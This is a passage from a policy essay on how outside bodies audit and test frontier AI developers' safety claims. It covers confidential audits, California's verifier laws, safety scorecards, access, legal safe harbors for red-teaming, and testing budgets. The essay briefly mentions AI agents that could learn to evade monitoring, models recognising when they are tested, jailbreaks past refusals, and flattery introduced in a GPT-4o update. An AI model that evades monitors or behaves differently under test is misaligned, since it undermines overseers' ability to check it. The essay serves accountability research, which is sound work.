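Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many of the facts that matter are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. If Anthropic had published the flaw in its monitoring before fixing it, attackers, and possibly its own agents, would have learned how to avoid detection. A vague description would have told readers very little. An expert bound by confidentiality could find the flaw and help fix it.

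The opposing view is that when an audit is confidential, the public simply has to trust the auditor as well as the developer. In Bovens's terms, the auditor is a forum to which the developer answers, but it is also an actor that should answer to somebody itself. If the developer pays the auditor, agrees the terms and reviews the report, the public may have no better reason to believe the audit than the system card.

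Kalkar and colleagues cite credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had an incentive to rate generously. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the American housing market collapsed. AI developers can also choose among evaluators, although there's much less evidence that this has produced lenient results.

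*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* raises the more basic objection that evaluation organisations assume developers may continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. This objection about the burden of proof is serious, but it applies to published evaluations as much as confidential ones. A government could also use confidential audits to put the burden on developers, by not letting them release a model until an auditor was satisfied.

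Financial auditing is a useful test of both positions. Investors rely on auditors to examine records they can't see themselves, so confidentiality alone doesn't make an audit worthless. They rely on these audits even though the company pays the auditor, which critics of AI auditing regard as a fatal flaw. But the system failed badly at the energy company Enron, whose auditor also did lucrative consulting work for it.

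In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to inspect auditors' work. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to support the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, but it doesn't choose who inspects the auditor's work.

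AI evaluators have no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the US. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both propose creating one, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Brundage et al. also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and researchers to urgently look for alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

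Kalkar and colleagues propose going further than financial auditing does. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing the work, regardless of its findings. If a developer withheld necessary information, the evaluator could publish a finding of insufficient evidence. This system would largely prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. But it would need a law, and the administrator would be powerful enough to need careful oversight.

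An oversight board would also have a harder job in AI than in finance. The PCAOB can compare an audit with established accounting and auditing standards, but AI evaluators often lack a proven method for measuring the danger in question. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex, and called the situation "a mess". A board could confirm that an evaluator followed the agreed procedure, but this would be of little use if the procedure didn't measure the danger.

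The comparison with finance doesn't support replacing publication with auditing either. A public company publishes its accounts along with the auditor's opinion, so investors know which claims the auditor has checked. If an AI developer published only an auditor's approval, readers wouldn't know what the auditor had approved. The best arrangement would be a detailed system card, a confidential audit of its claims, and a published report from an auditor that the developer can't replace for being critical. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will be a step towards this, although developers will still choose their auditors.

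### What California's new laws leave voluntary

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess whether an AI system meets specified criteria. To earn it, an organisation must show the state's Government Operations Agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as designated verifiers must have it by 2028. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

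Kalkar and colleagues explain that SB 813 doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to have it evaluated. A developer can keep testing its own models, or use outside evaluators only when it wants to. Registration under AB 1405 will make it easier to find out who claims to be an AI auditor, but being registered doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the auditor's work.

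Even so, the designation could be useful. A hospital choosing an AI product could ask for an assessment by a designated verifier, and an insurer could charge less for a product that had one. Connecticut's own pilot programme, which will approve up to five verifiers, offers a stronger incentive because the companies they verify can obtain evidence to support them in civil lawsuits. But a company might seek verification mainly for legal protection, and prefer whichever approved verifier seemed easiest to satisfy.

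Congress is considering making outside assessments compulsory. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by a verifier licensed through the Department of Commerce, but only for catastrophic risks.

If SecureBio obtained California's designation, readers would have an official reason to trust its expertise, but the state's laws would still allow OpenAI to offer it only four days with the next model.

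## What would civil society need to test these claims itself?

Universities, consumer groups and charities can check some of a developer's claims without being invited to test its models. The easiest way is to read and score what developers publish. Testing publicly available products takes more money and skill, but some groups do it. Hardly any can verify claims about what happens inside a company, such as how an unreleased model behaved or which results the developer left out.

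### Scoring the documents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the staff averaged the grades.

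Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI fell 0.05 short of a D-. The reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether one strict reviewer kept either company from the higher grade.

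The questionnaire may be more valuable than the grades. It asks, for example, whether a company's outside evaluators have financial ties to the company or depend on it commercially, which published evaluation reports hardly ever disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the Future of Life Institute published their answers in full. The other four companies didn't reply.

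The main weakness is that the graders have to assume official reports are truthful, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. A developer could therefore improve its grade by publishing false test results. Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy position, such as whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Encode does not sell AI models, but OpenAI could fairly say that Revanur's organisation had already taken a side.

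Mistral, which came last, complained that the grading doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which people can download and modify. The complaint is partly reasonable, since a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But the three Chinese companies also make open models and all scored higher, and Mistral could have explained its approach by answering the questionnaire.

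SaferAI, another non-profit, examines fewer documents in more depth. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' rulebooks for dangerous capabilities against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a particular score.

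The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 51%. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The scores date from 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

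Careful reading can reveal a lot without special access. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything, because the criteria measure only whether a commitment exists. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check the reasoning behind the scores.

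Scorecards can also produce very different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Scorecards that agree may not be fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

A small organisation can afford to do this work. SaferAI's team read just over 100 pages of frameworks, and four researchers did the scoring and checking. Journalists, legislators and business customers probably benefit most. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the Index more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. Parents can't use a company's grade to predict what its chatbot will say to their children.

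### Testing the products

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and apps for families, comes closer to answering the parent's question. Its testers try risky conversations with AI products through accounts set up for children or teenagers. In September 2025 it rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Google's Gemini "high risk". Google objected that some of the tests seemed to involve features that under-18s couldn't use, but said it couldn't be sure without seeing the questions. Outsiders make much the same complaint about system cards, and a group that wants developers to publish their methods should publish its own as far as it safely can.

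Product tests have an advantage over a developer's own tests because they cover what people actually use, including the filters and standing instructions. They can also take very little effort when a claim is absolute, as Offlimits showed with its single photograph.

Universities and research communities tend to build benchmarks that others can reuse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes several from Africa. One of them, AfroBench, covers 15 tasks in 64 African languages, and its designers made a smaller version for people who can't afford to run the full benchmark. None of the projects had access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to influence the decision to release it.

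Local knowledge can expose problems that a larger test from elsewhere would miss. Kenyan researchers reviewed HealthBench, the medical test that OpenAI uses in the Astra card. They objected that it relies on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases and makes Western assumptions about medical care. Even the corrected HealthBench scores may therefore be a poor guide for a clinic in Kenya. The researchers needed only public documents to make this criticism, but they haven't run the alternative test they proposed.

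When government institutes tested models in ten languages, some Kiswahili answers gave part of the harmful instructions along with a disclaimer. Someone who didn't know the language might see the disclaimer in a translation and count the answer as safe.

### What a prompt can't reveal

Suppose a chatbot refuses 300 requests for help with a weapon. An ordinary user can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has it but refuses to share it, or wrote a dangerous answer that a separate filter deleted. The difference matters because a jailbreak might get past a refusal, and someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

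Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers often need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. Several kinds of access would help with the example above:

- **A version without filters** would show what the filters had been blocking.
- **Permission to retrain the model slightly** could bring out knowledge that it normally refuses to reveal.
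- **The model's internal calculations** might show whether it had recognised that it was being tested.
- **Internal documents and staff** could show whether the developer had seen different results in its own tests.

For claims about a whole company, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how it trains its models, allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. They suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This might work for a university laboratory, but it would be awkward for a community group, which could hardly promise secrecy and then tell its members what it had found.

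A developer that scores badly on explaining itself can still be much easier to test independently than one that scores well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Safety Index but keep their best models closed. Mistral and DeepSeek failed, yet anyone with enough computing power can download their open models, test them with or without safeguards, and keep a copy indefinitely.

Testers of closed models also need versions that stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A tester can apply this rule only if the developer labels each version and announces changes. To confirm a surprising result, the tester also needs access to the old version.

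Developers have reasons not to keep every version on sale. Old models take up computing power, and some have faults that people should be protected from, such as the flattery that an update introduced in GPT-4o. But a developer could keep a withdrawn version available only to approved researchers.

### Permission to test and to publish

Good safety testers, like attackers, try to get a model to produce things it shouldn't. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this, so a developer may close a tester's account or threaten to sue.

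*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. In 2025, Longpre and others also proposed standard flaw reports, which developers could share with one another because the same flaw often affects several companies' models.

Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Brundage and colleagues favour "targeted" protection that depends on testers following established good practice and leaves injured people someone to sue. For example, a tester could register a plan beforehand and give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

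A developer's promise also can't bind a prosecutor, or a person whose photograph a tester uses without permission. Testing whether a model will produce images of child sexual abuse is particularly risky, because in many countries making or possessing such an image is a crime whatever the motive. Only legislation could protect people who do this kind of testing.

Adan and colleagues looked at the schemes through which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft give researchers free credits to use models. None of these schemes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, and researchers must reapply when the credits run out. A researcher with a harsh finding might wonder whether her next application will succeed, even if the company would never hold the finding against her.

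### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a developer claims that a new version of its chatbot fails on 1% of risky prompts, compared with 2% for the old version. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

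The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 2,300 prompts per version, the tester would expect about 23 failures from the new version and 46 from the old one. Detecting smaller differences takes far more prompts, about 163,000 per version to tell a 1% failure rate from 1.1%.

Large differences are much easier to detect. GPT-5.5 Instant's score on emotional reliance dropped from 99.5% to 96.3%, which OpenAI said wasn't statistically significant. By the same formula, detecting a drop of that size would take about 310 independent messages per version. It's therefore likely that OpenAI's test was smaller than this or that the messages within each conversation were too similar to count separately. A consumer group could afford a test large enough to determine whether the drop was real.

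### An illustrative budget

A consumer group might want to measure emotional reliance in four chatbots, four times a year. It could write 300 scenarios, run each one ten times on each chatbot, and let every conversation last 20 exchanges. The prices and salaries below are assumptions, so the totals are only a guide to scale.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. If a user's message is 100 tokens and the reply is 300, the chatbot writes 6,000 tokens in a conversation. But it rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so it reads about 78,000. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, this costs 54 cents. Using a second model to play the user and a third to grade the result brings the cost to about $1.02. One round of tests on one chatbot therefore costs

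300 scenarios × 10 attempts × $1.02 ≈ $3,100.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | 16 rounds of 3,000 conversations | $49,000 |
| People to check a tenth of the grades | 4,800 conversations, 15 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $72,000 |
| Two research engineers | $180,000 each, including overheads | $360,000 |
| A psychologist, half time | | $70,000 |
| A panel of teenagers and parents | | $20,000 |
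| Legal advice and insurance | | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$611,000** |

The models account for only 8% of the total cost, so free credits would save little while making the group depend on the companies it is testing. The African projects also suggest that computing is often not the main obstacle. A Barcelona-led ultrasound study that used data from hospitals in five African countries needed only one ordinary graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

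Cutting the human checks would save money but make the results less reliable. In an international test of AI agents, automated graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model.

The 3,000 conversations in each round may also provide less evidence than they appear to, because ten attempts at the same scenario tend to produce similar results. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the 3,000 conversations would provide only as much evidence as about 1,070 independent ones, too few to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. The group could instead write 3,000 scenarios and run each once for the same computing cost. At half an hour per scenario and $60 an hour, writing the extra 2,700 would cost $81,000, though the group could reuse them.

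In tests of agents, the tokens could cost more than the two engineers. If each attempt at a long task used 5 million tokens at an average of $5 per million, a round of 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $25,000, and sixteen rounds would cost $400,000. Costs can also be higher in languages that AI models handle poorly, because the same amount of useful text takes more tokens. Researchers outside the United States also have to pay in dollars.

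### Taking part and being in charge

A group can have money, skill and access and still have little say over the test it contributes to. Adan and colleagues offer a framework for seeing who is in charge, under four headings:

- **Power** covers who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computing, funding and models that the test needs.
- **Access** covers the terms on which the testers can use these resources, and for how long.
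- **Adequacy** is about whether the test is rigorous and suits the place whose risks it is supposed to measure.
- **Independence** means that the testers can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue, without needing anyone else's approval.

They applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In four projects, institutions outside Africa controlled the resources and all or most of the design, while any African participants mainly contributed data, language skills or tasks. Africans designed the other eight, but where they did not fully control the resources, their independence was at most partial.

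Only two of the twelve projects achieved high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, which left the design to Sunbird. It needed about 20 hours on high-end processors. A group of South African universities used its own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

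Neither of the two highly independent projects checked a large developer's claims. Sunbird tested speech-recognition models it had trained itself, and the South African team adapted existing models to detect the mood of tweets. Uhura, which tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in African languages, is closer to what civil society would need to do. But OpenAI provided free credits for the project, and several of Uhura's authors worked at the company. This doesn't mean the results were biased, but OpenAI could have ended the project by withdrawing the credits.

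Adan and colleagues found a similar division of work in three joint tests by ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies in rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the 2025 test of agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to notice some of the errors but had little control over the grading.

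Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running models in any of the three tests, so poverty alone doesn't explain Kenya's case. Both countries may have preferred to specialise, and public reports may omit some of what they did. Even so, Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of the results but have no documented right to rerun their own tasks.

A charity that a developer invites to contribute a few test questions could easily end up in the same position. The remedies that Adan and colleagues propose for joint tests would help here too. Each participant would lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models under written terms lasting several years. Participants could also publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build.

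### Who could pay, and who could grant access?

All twelve African projects depended on money or credits that would run out. A team whose work ends with its grant can test one version of a model but can't follow it through later updates. The most useful funding would therefore last several years and come from someone with no stake in which developer looks bad.

Foundations can start quickly and leave the design to the testers, as the Hewlett Foundation did with Sunbird. But a foundation that cares mainly about catastrophic risks may not pay for tests of medical advice in Kiswahili. When donors pool their money with industry, testers may also worry about offending some of their funders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. On the illustrative budget above,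 $10 million would pay for three teams for about five years.

A levy would make developers pay for testing without letting them choose the tester. New York and Illinois already plan to charge developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for evaluators, which could also support civil society. A levy of 0.01% on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $1 million a year, more than the hypothetical consumer group would need. Developers would probably lobby over who receives the money, so the law would need to protect the body that distributes it.

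Governments can afford much larger sums. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but that money built expertise inside government, and little of it was for independent groups. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or uses their models in its armed forces, may also be reluctant to pay for criticism of those companies.

A shared testing centre could let any of this money fund more projects. It would employ the engineers and lawyers, hold the contracts with developers and run a secure laboratory, while charities and universities brought their own questions and knowledge. Engineers and legal costs make up $400,000 of the $611,000 budget above. If the same staff could serve three projects, each would cost about $344,000. But the centre could end up in Singapore's position in the joint tests, running everyone's questions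 by its own rules. Written rights for the participating groups would protect against this better than a larger budget.

None of these funds could make a developer open its closed models to a critic. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows how a law might do so. A researcher who wants data from a very large online platform or search engine can apply to a national regulator. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data she needs to study systemic risks in the EU, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. She must publish her results free of charge.

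This right covers data about platforms, so it might help someone study the spread of Grok's images on X. It doesn't entitle them to a version of Grok without filters, and it doesn't cover a separate chatbot unless the Commission designates the chatbot as a very large service. Community groups would usually need to partner with a university or research institute.

A similar law for AI could let approved researchers use a fixed version of a model for two years, at cost, with fewer filters if their research required it. The regulator could restrict tests involving biological weapons to a few specialists. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks, but they already give outside evaluators this kind of access when they choose to. If the law provided no funding, well-funded universities would probably make most of the applications, and the groups that know most about everyday harms would still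 be limited to the public product.
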